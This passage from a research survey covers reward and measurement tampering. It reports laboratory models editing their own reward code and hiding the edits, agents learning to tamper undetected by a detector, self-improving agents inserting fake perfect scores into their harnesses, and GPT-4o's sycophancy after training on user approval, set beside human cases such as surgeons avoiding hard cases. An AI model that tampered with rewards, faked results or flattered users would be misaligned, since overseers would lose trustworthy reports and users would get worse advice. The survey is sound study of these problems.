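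Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the assistant's policy. The assistant carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. If the assistant currently tampers half the time, the tampering adds an average of 5 points to the rating, whichever action the supervisor rates.

| Action | True rating | Average recorded rating, ordinary training | Average recorded rating, decoupled approval |
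|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Alter the software | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The recorded ratings are still wrong, but answering again leads by 5 points, and the average direction of training depends only on the difference. In symbols, let k be the rated action, δ(k) its true rating, c the corruption, and ∇ log π(k) the adjustment that makes k more likely. Then

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)],

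because c is independent of k and the adjustment averages zero over the policy's own actions.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The positions of movable blocks store the feedback, so an agent can corrupt it by moving the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
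| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action (decoupled) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidents. Approval reduced tampering even without decoupling, because an agent that considers only the next rating has no reason to seek out future chances to tamper, though it still tampered when it came across a chance. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%.

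The penalty relied on a detector that caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The penalty still failed, because an agent that did train against the detector learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues conclude that detection works best alongside a method that removes the incentive to tamper, or as a check before release. Their experiment is a full example of a trained incentive, because the agents were rewarded based on feedback that they learned to corrupt.

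The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. An assistant that persuaded its supervisor that flattery is helpful would raise the ratings of flattery in particular, and decoupling would not cancel that increase. The method also loses much of the appeal of outcome rewards, because the supervisor has to predict the consequences of an action nobody has taken. In the experiment, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge such actions without seeing their results, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement.

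### Whether all the signs are good for the right reason

If developers keep the outcome reward, they need to know which of their good results are real. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of test cases for this problem, with several measurements of the outcome in each case.

In the simplest set, a short computer program starts with a diamond in a vault. A robber and a protector then act on the vault, and three measurements follow: whether something in the vault shines like a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description mentions one. In a real success, all three are positive because the diamond is still there, while a fake success is one where all three are positive even though the diamond is gone. In one fake success, a rock as hard as the diamond has replaced it, and the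 program has falsified the other two measurements.

Developers get 5,000 trusted cases, simple enough that the measurements are known to be right. They also get 20,000 untrusted cases, of which 40% are real successes and 10% are fake ones, but they aren't told which are which. They try to turn a language model trained to predict the measurements into a detector of the diamond. In every trusted case, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are either both true or both false, so training on those cases can't determine which of the two the detector will learn.

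The model has already learned about tampering in order to predict the measurements, and Roger and colleagues hope to use what it learned. Tampering sometimes fails partway, leaving measurements that disagree. One method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise those cases, then looks for the same signs where every measurement is positive. The researchers score each method by how often it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on the true answers provides an upper bound.

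| Test cases | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, description | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | The best method helped but stayed far below the ceiling |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features that an edit should then add | The best method beat the simple ones but stayed below the ceiling |
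| Function correctness | A program is correct | Its results on 5 to 10 tests | No method came close to the ceiling |

Roger and colleagues give two accounts of the diamond results, and only one places the four methods close to the ceiling. Looking for signs of failed tampering worked best on the stories, where some simple methods did worse than guessing. But this method would have no failures to learn from if a system tampered only when it was sure to succeed.

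The function-correctness set is the closest to a problem developers already have, but its fake successes are arguably not tampering. In one example, a function meant to add two numbers instead doubles the first, and it passes because both tests add a number to itself. The tests ran properly but were badly chosen. More generally, Roger and colleagues constructed the discrepancies themselves and trained no model to tamper, so the results are evidence about detection, not incentives.

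*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) addresses the related task of determining whether a model produced a new output by the same internal mechanisms as its normal ones. It also starts from trusted cases, and compares new cases with them using influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same model parameters. This method could work without several measurements of each outcome, but an honest solution of an unfamiliar kind might also look anomalous.

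### What language models have done in the laboratory

A 2024 experiment by Anthropic was an early test of whether minor cheating leads to tampering. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code, a setting it had not been trained in. The model changed the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with the code in 100,000 trials.

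Training the model to be harmless didn't significantly change these rates. Training away the sycophancy reduced them substantially, but not to zero. The researchers had rewarded the earlier cheating but not the tampering, so the tampering is evidence that a trained incentive can generalise to a new form of steering. Anthropic stressed how artificial the conditions were. The model knew it was in training and could write plans it believed nobody would read, and the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary models would tamper.

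A model can also influence its reward without access to any code, because its training data often comes from people comparing its own answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give two kinds of answer to certain prompts: good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, an answer with the word beat one without it, and the reverse happened in 0.12%. Human judges showed a similar pattern.

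Given two answers that were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with the word 77% of the time, because rankings don't record the reason for a preference. Further training on these preferences raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of several answers also amplified more harmful biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

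Calling this "tampering" is misleading, because the rankings were accurate and the error came from inferring too much from them. Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into the model, and the bias did not grow when they removed that link. The experiment shows how a model's habits can affect its own reward, but it does not show that any model would learn to exploit this.

Self-improving agents have more direct access to their measurements. Such an agent repeatedly rewrites its harness, the software that runs a language model, scores its results and records them. A selection step keeps the versions that score well. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search published records from five systems for changes that compromised this process. One such change replaced a measured accuracy with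 a perfect score.

| System | Rounds with at least one suspect change |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

The final best agents still carried an average of 5.2 of these changes in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some of the changes dated from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds.

The rates are probably a poor guide to how often agents falsify their scores. Wang and colleagues define tampering regardless of intent or whether the change improved the score, and they include faults such as missing components and results credited to the wrong version, so many findings could be ordinary bugs. In a test with planted changes, their auditor found only 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a round with ten harmless changes would have a 48% chance of at least one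 false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the planted changes resembled real tampering and most ordinary changes don't.

These systems still create an incentive to tamper, because selecting versions by their recorded scores rewards any change that inflates those scores, much as population-based training rewarded the cooperators in Krueger and colleagues' tests. But the audit doesn't establish that the suspect changes survived for this reason. Researchers could test this by rerunning the selection with a scorer that the agents can't edit and checking whether such changes become rarer.

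## What deployed systems show

Companies train chat models on the reactions of real users, but they rarely publish how. OpenAI and Meta have each given an account detailed enough to examine, OpenAI after an update to ChatGPT went wrong and Meta after building fifteen versions of a chat model meant to be engaging. Independent researchers can't see the rewards used to train such products, but they can measure how much the products influence people and whether people want or benefit from the result.

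### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

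OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

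A made-up example shows how a modest change could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply two points higher. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal still scores the honest reply higher.

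The tests before release gave little warning. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's user trials track thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, and usage. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on these measures, so the trial was a poor check on a model whose reward included approval.

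In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, three days later, it was more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed, and it said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

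We therefore know that OpenAI added users' approval to the reward and that the resulting model was sycophantic. The added signal plausibly caused the sycophancy, since laboratory training on approval has produced similar behaviour, but this remains a conjecture. Neither statement reports the obvious test of training the same update without the new signal and comparing the two models. The statements also don't address whether the model singled out vulnerable users, as some laboratory models did.

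### Fifteen versions of a chat model

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind these characters. Meta started from Llama 3.1, developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, and released eight more by spring 2025.

Their goal was to raise two measures of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters, averaged over everyone in the test. Depth is how much people use them, averaged over those who use them at all. Neither measure can score a single reply, so the training relied on substitutes:

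1. Annotators compared replies, many of them in conversations taken from real traffic, and chose the more engaging one. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the main reward.
2. Other models learned from users' behaviour to predict whether a reply would get a thumbs up, or another message within ten minutes. These predictions helped select example replies for the chat model to imitate.
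3. Each new version then went through a seven-day randomised trial on real users, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one.

The trials after launch gave these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows how often the reward model rated the new version's replies to real users' messages higher than the old version's.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model prefers new version |
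|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% |
| 9 | 1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% |
| 10 | 2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% |
| 11 | 4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% |
| 12 | 0.1% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% |
| 13 | 2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% |
| 14 | 8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% |
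| 15 | 0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% |

Because Meta assigned users at random, the differences in engagement are very likely due to the new versions. Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Nie and colleagues report seven, but their own figures show that version 8 slightly lowered breadth. For five versions the gain in breadth is too large to put down to chance, and the same is true of depth.

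Some of the gains had ordinary causes, and people may well have used the characters more because the characters were better. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%. The team also greatly reduced the number of English replies to people writing in Hindi. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

### What Meta monitored

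The reward model for users' conversations rated version 12 higher than any other version, but users engaged less deeply with it. A second reward model, for internal test conversations, favored it in only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chat model had learned to exploit the first reward model's errors, and they now treat a large gap between the two reward models' results as a warning. They also set a 65% limit on how often a reward model should favor a new version, and say that later versions stayed within it. But version 14 reached 68.1% on users' conversations and had the largest gain in breadth, so the exact limit has little support.

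They also decided against using predicted thumbs up as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so a model trained on those ratings learns to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the problem in ChatGPT. Users also tend to ignore early clarifying questions and reward the final answer, which would teach a model to stop asking them. Both problems come from the timing of feedback, so they could arise even if every user were sensible and honest.

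Other safeguards dealt with harmful content. Automatic classifiers screened the training conversations and blocked unsafe messages and replies, and staff reviewed doubtful characters. A new version could go live only after passing automated safety tests and checks by testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* is good evidence that a company can train repeatedly for engagement, notice when a reward model has stopped tracking it, and recover.

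It is much weaker evidence that the training served users. Nie and colleagues report no test for sycophancy and no measure of well-being, dependence on the characters, or whether people were glad to have spent more time with them. They count a more positive tone and less preaching as improvements. These often are improvements, but a model that stopped giving useful but unwelcome warnings could score better on both. A week is also too short to detect harm that builds up slowly.

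It is also unknown whether the model learned to form habits in its users. The reinforcement learning scored only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so it did not reward the model for bringing a user back the next day. But the team chose between training methods using week-long trials, which did measure later use. This kind of selection brought out a hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, though Meta compared far fewer models, over many months.

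### Engagement and what users say they want

Meta's missing measures would matter less if the things people used most were reliably the things they most wanted. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this was true on Twitter, whose ranking algorithm predicted which tweets a user would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

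| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking, compared with date order (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

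Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with tweets in date order. Yet participants valued the tweets it chose only slightly more overall, and they valued the political tweets it chose less. A rise in use is therefore weak evidence that users are getting what they want.

Asking users directly what they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, the feeds contained less anger and hostility. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

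The audit compares two sets of tweets at one moment, so it can't show that the algorithm changed anyone's tastes the way the simulated recommenders did. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than the average Twitter user. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation over up to three months. The simplest reading is that Twitter's algorithm found tweets that users were already inclined to react to, which requires no long-term plan to change them.

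### How far a ranking moves people

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how strongly the order of search results affects what people click on. They used a quantity called performative power, which is the largest average change in an outcome that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. Here the outcome was whether a user clicked on the result that the search engine would normally put first.

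For five months, a browser extension randomly rearranged some of the search results seen by 85 volunteers, who did not know which searches it had changed. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google. The result that would normally appear first got 43% of clicks when shown first, 24% when shown second and about 16% when shown third. The researchers tried only a few small rearrangements, so these figures give a lower limit on how much Google could shift clicks by reordering results, at least among people like the volunteers, whom the researchers had recruited personally.

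Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Clicks alone would therefore tend to confirm whatever ranking a search engine chose, like a self-fulfilling forecast. Relevance still mattered, because the normal top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those arriving while the site ranks first or second. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic if it also added ads and shopping boxes above the results.

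The experiment shows how much a search engine could gain by steering clicks, but the researchers did the steering themselves, so it provides no evidence that Google's algorithm had learned to do so for reward. In the antitrust case that prompted the study, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over an update that demoted rival shopping services and promoted Google's own. A platform can influence people on a large scale because its managers chose to, or by accident, even if no system has learned that influencing people increases its reward.

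### Advice that people follow

Chatbots also influence decisions people make offline. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people, chosen to represent the British population. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers followed up after two weeks, and that the figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. Luettgau and colleagues found that the advice did not improve participants' well-being.

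This is evidence of influence, but not of steering, because the trial did not reward GPT-4o for getting people to comply. The 75% figure is also self-reported, and some people may have done the same thing without the advice. The trial suggests that "the user followed the advice" would be a bad outcome reward, because an assistant could score well on it without making anyone better off.

People don't follow advice blindly, however. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This offers some protection against a careless adviser, but less against one rewarded when people follow its advice, which could learn to write justifications that merely sound good.

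Companies are poorly placed to notice the difference. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. A thumbs up or another message within ten minutes comes too early to show this. Luettgau and colleagues found out by asking participants again later.

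## People paid by results, and the avoidance of hard cases

Governments and employers have long tracked the results of professionals' work, and many have published those results or tied pay to them. They can record, for example, whether a surgeon's patients survived or whether a jobless person found work. Like an AI system trained on outcomes, the professionals can then improve their record by doing the job better or in some other way.

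### Paying for one part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic account of what happens when an employer can measure only some of the work. A worker divides effort t among several tasks, at a personal cost C(t). The employer receives a benefit B(t) but sees only an imperfect measurement x, and pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the strength of the incentive. With a single measurement, the best contract for the two of them together maximises

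B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²,

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the random variation in the measurement. The employer can't choose t directly, because the worker will pick whatever division of effort suits them under the contract.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on jobs where the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided among tasks. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week, 20 on skills covered by a standard test and 20 on writing and curiosity, which the test doesn't cover. Suppose the benefit to pupils is the square root of the product of these two amounts, which is 20. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher works 50 hours. But each hour on untested work now forfeits some of the bonus, so the teacher spends all 50 on tested skills and the benefit to pupils falls to zero.

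Real teachers would rarely go that far, since they care about their pupils and good writing may help with the test. But the example shows why a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the test measures basic skills accurately. The harder it is to measure the rest of the job, the weaker the bonus should be for the part that can be measured. An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks and a strong bonus to one worker and the other tasks to someone else.

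The model also allows for activities that change the measurement without producing anything of value, such as manipulating accounts. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

### A surgeon's average

Measuring an outcome that everyone agrees matters, such as survival, doesn't remove the problem. For example, a surgeon might see 90 easy patients and 10 hard ones. Easy patients survive 98% of the time after surgery. Hard patients survive 80% of the time with surgery and 50% without it, so operating raises a hard patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points.

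| Surgeon's policy | Average survival among patients operated on | Average survival among all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Refuse the hard patients | 98.0% | 93.2% |

Refusing the hard patients cuts the surgeon's published death rate from 3.8% to 2.0%, but on average three more people die. This is called hard-case avoidance, or cream-skimming. The surgeon could also keep the hard patients and add easy ones. Another 90 operations on easy patients would lower the death rate from 3.8% to 2.9%, whether or not those patients needed surgery.

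The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's results with those expected for similar patients. In New York, as Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe, the state collects data on roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, and uses a statistical model to predict each patient's chance of dying in hospital. The adjusted death rate is

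(actual death rate / predicted death rate) × statewide death rate.

If the predictions are right, the surgeon in the example has 3.8 expected deaths with the hard patients and 1.8 without them. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1 either way, so the surgeon gains nothing by refusing them. But if the hard patients are frailer than their records show, the model might put their chance of dying at 15% when it is really 20%. A surgeon who accepts them then appears to have 15% more deaths than expected, and can remove the excess by turning them away.

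*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that surgeons are likely to know more about a patient than any database records. It adds that even a risk adjustment that is right on average may not be enough to stop surgeons from avoiding hard cases. A poor surgeon may prefer easy patients because good and bad surgeons get similar results with them, which makes the poor surgeon harder to identify. Surgeons may also avoid hard operations because the results vary more, with about eight times the variance of easy ones in the paper's example, and they may fear a run of bad luck more than they value a run of good luck.

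### Report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Dranove and colleagues compared these two states with the rest of the country, using Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994.

They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, about 1.77 million people, as well as those who had bypass surgery. Including all the heart attack patients was their most useful decision, because a surgeon can decline to operate on someone, but a report card is unlikely to change who has a heart attack. They measured how ill patients already were by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

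| Patients | Change in earlier spending, 1990–94, New York and Pennsylvania | Change in all other states |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Everyone having bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% |

The average health of heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients as a group became healthier in the two states with report cards. After the researchers accounted for other differences, the average severity of illness among bypass patients in those two states had fallen by about 4–5% relative to other states.

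Surgeons seem to have done this largely by adding easy cases. A heart-attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. All of the increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, the bypass rate hardly changed in the main analysis, though it fell by about one percentage point when the comparison was limited to neighbouring states. Sicker patients also became less likely to have angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, and treatment began later.

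Healthier patients gained little from the additional surgery. For sicker patients, Dranove and colleagues estimate that hospital readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly two percentage points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but there was no significant change in another.

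When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, the share who died within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. They attribute the fall to healthier patients rather than better care. An evaluator with only those patients' records would have called the policy a success.

The reports did shift a larger share of the sickest patients to teaching hospitals, which suggests that people who needed skilled care were more likely to reach it. Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured at most the first four years of reporting, before hospitals had much time to improve. Only two states adopted the policy, so something else that happened there could explain part of the difference, although the main results held when the study allowed for earlier trends.

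### Studies that found less avoidance

*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found no sign that New York's elderly patients were losing access to surgery. Between 1987 and 1992, the share who left the state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationally, and heart-attack patients became more likely to have a bypass.

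Much of this is compatible with the later study. Dranove and colleagues also found more bypass surgery after heart attacks and fewer deaths among those who had it, but they separated sick patients from healthy ones. The main conflict is over which patients had surgery, because Peterson and colleagues report that patients' risk before surgery was rising. Their data end in 1992, the year New York first released surgeons' individual results, so they provide little evidence of how surgeons behaved once those results were public.

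Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the first year after the state identified a hospital as having unusually high mortality, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of its usual number. All of the loss was among low-risk patients. If these hospitals had been turning away hard cases to protect their records, the loss should have been among high-risk patients. Their risk-adjusted death rate also dropped by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8%.

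Some of that improvement may be due to chance, since a hospital is more likely to be flagged after an unusually bad period. The comparison also can't detect caution that spread to every hospital in the state. Still, the comparison is reasonable evidence that report cards moved patients away from poor hospitals and may have led those hospitals to improve. A measure can produce both real improvement and avoidance of hard cases, so researchers who look for only one may miss the other.

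Surgeons themselves often say that they avoid risk. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-designed question, which asked New York surgeons about two patients at equal risk, one needing a bypass, which the state reported, and one needing repair of a torn aorta, which it did not. Two thirds were less willing to operate on the bypass patient. Because the risk was the same, this suggests that the reporting itself made them reluctant, although the patients were imaginary.

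Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, studied 111,431 people diagnosed with bowel cancer in England between 2011 and 2015, a period in which the health service began publishing individual surgeons' death rates. According to the Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons outcomes* (2018), the study found no evidence that surgeons avoided hard cases or manipulated data, and deaths after planned surgery fell substantially. Yet in *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*, most of the trainees believed that publication had caused both avoidance and manipulation.

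The two groups practise different kinds of surgery, so both could be right. Trainees may also be repeating a belief common in their profession. The bowel-cancer study, like the heart-attack study, started from everyone diagnosed, which is a strength. But it compares the periods before and after publication, and a summary from LSHTM, a London university specialising in public health, notes that this can't firmly establish cause and effect.

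### Leaving the hardest cases out of the score

New York also published death rates after angioplasty, but officials tried a different remedy for these. Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood, often die whatever the doctor does. *The double edged sword of public mortality reporting* explains that the state excluded these patients from its published figures on a trial basis in 2006 and permanently in 2008.

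NEJM Journal Watch reports that McCabe and colleagues studied the change using records of 45,977 heart-attack patients in shock, a quarter of them in New York. They compared 2002–05 with 2006–12. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that, after adjustment for patients' characteristics, the use of angioplasty rose by 28% in New York and 9% in the comparison states. Angioplasty use was still lower in New York throughout.

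The increase in treatment after the state stopped counting these deaths is some of the best evidence that scoring had caused avoidance. The remaining gap may reflect habit, or doubts about whether a given patient would qualify for the exemption. New York added another exemption in 2010, for selected patients with cardiac arrest and coma. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017) studied this exemption in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*.

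Avoiding hard cases isn't always harmful. Karen Joynt and colleagues compared heart-attack patients in three states that reported angioplasty results with patients in nearby states that did not. According to NEJM's summary of the study, 37.7% had angioplasty in the reporting states and 42.7% elsewhere, with the largest differences among the patients at highest risk, but overall mortality was no different. Some of the missing procedures may not have helped. In the surgeon example, refusal leads to deaths only because surgery adds 30 percentage points to a hard patient's chance of survival, and the surgeon would be right to refuse if it added nothing.

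Exemptions and risk adjustment can also be gamed, because both depend on how somebody classifies the patient. A doctor who records that a dying patient was in shock removes the death from the published average. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, an article on surgical mortality figures, describes a drastic rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of British hospital deaths recorded under palliative care, and interprets it as hospitals adjusting their ratio of actual to expected deaths. For example, a hospital with 38 deaths looks average if 38 were expected, but 12% better than average if new codes raise the expected number to 43. Better palliative care could explain part of the rise, so this form of gaming is hard to prove. The article also lists other forms of gaming, such as transferring patients and changing the recorded class of an operation.

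A simpler problem arises when professionals choose their own measures, because they can pick the ones they already do well on. *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* found that large American medical practices were more likely to choose patient-experience scores as a basis for payment if their scores were already good. Requiring practices to publish their scores did not improve the scores over the next two to three years.

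### Job seekers

A more ambitious remedy is to pay for the difference the professional makes. Suppose an easy patient would survive 95% of the time without surgery. Operating then adds 3 percentage points to that patient's chance of survival, compared with 30 for a hard patient. A surgeon paid for added survival would therefore seek out the hard cases. Ordinary risk adjustment doesn't provide this incentive, because it compares a surgeon's results with those of other surgeons instead of with the results of not operating. Paying for added survival is difficult because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

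Under the US Job Training Partnership Act, training centres could earn bonuses if enough of their trainees had jobs and good wages soon after finishing. A centre could score well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) compared such short-term results with a randomised experiment's estimates of how much the training had helped. The two were only weakly related, and sometimes better short-term results went with smaller long-term gains.

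However, in earlier work with Christopher Taber, Heckman and Smith found that caseworkers at a centre in Texas tended to favour the least employable applicants, even though this made the centre's targets harder to meet. The caseworkers apparently saw their job as helping those most in need. A professional norm can therefore outweigh a bonus, though one centre isn't enough to tell how common that attitude was.

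The UK's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid contractors mostly for getting long-term unemployed people into work and keeping them there. The government offered more for groups it expected to be harder to help. The maximum payment per person ranged from about £3,800 for a young jobseeker to about £13,700 for some people who had been on incapacity benefits. The government's early evaluation still found signs that contractors were concentrating on the people most ready for work and giving the others little help.

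The higher price might not have been enough to offset a low chance of success. A young jobseeker with a 60% chance of earning the contractor the full £3,800 is worth £2,280 on average. Someone with a 5% chance of earning it £13,700 is worth £685, which may not cover the cost of helping them. Raising the price for the whole group would mostly reward contractors for its easiest members, because contractors can still tell who within each group is likely to find work.

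### Teachers who changed the answers

Teachers usually can't choose their pupils, but some have been able to alter their pupils' answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools, where low scores could put a school on probation or make a pupil repeat a year. They searched for classes with both a large jump in scores that disappeared the following year and an improbable run of identical answers, as if someone had filled in the same block of questions on many sheets.

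Jacob and Levitt's "Rotten Apples" (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that it increased when the stakes rose. The figure is a minimum because the method would miss teachers who changed answers more carefully.

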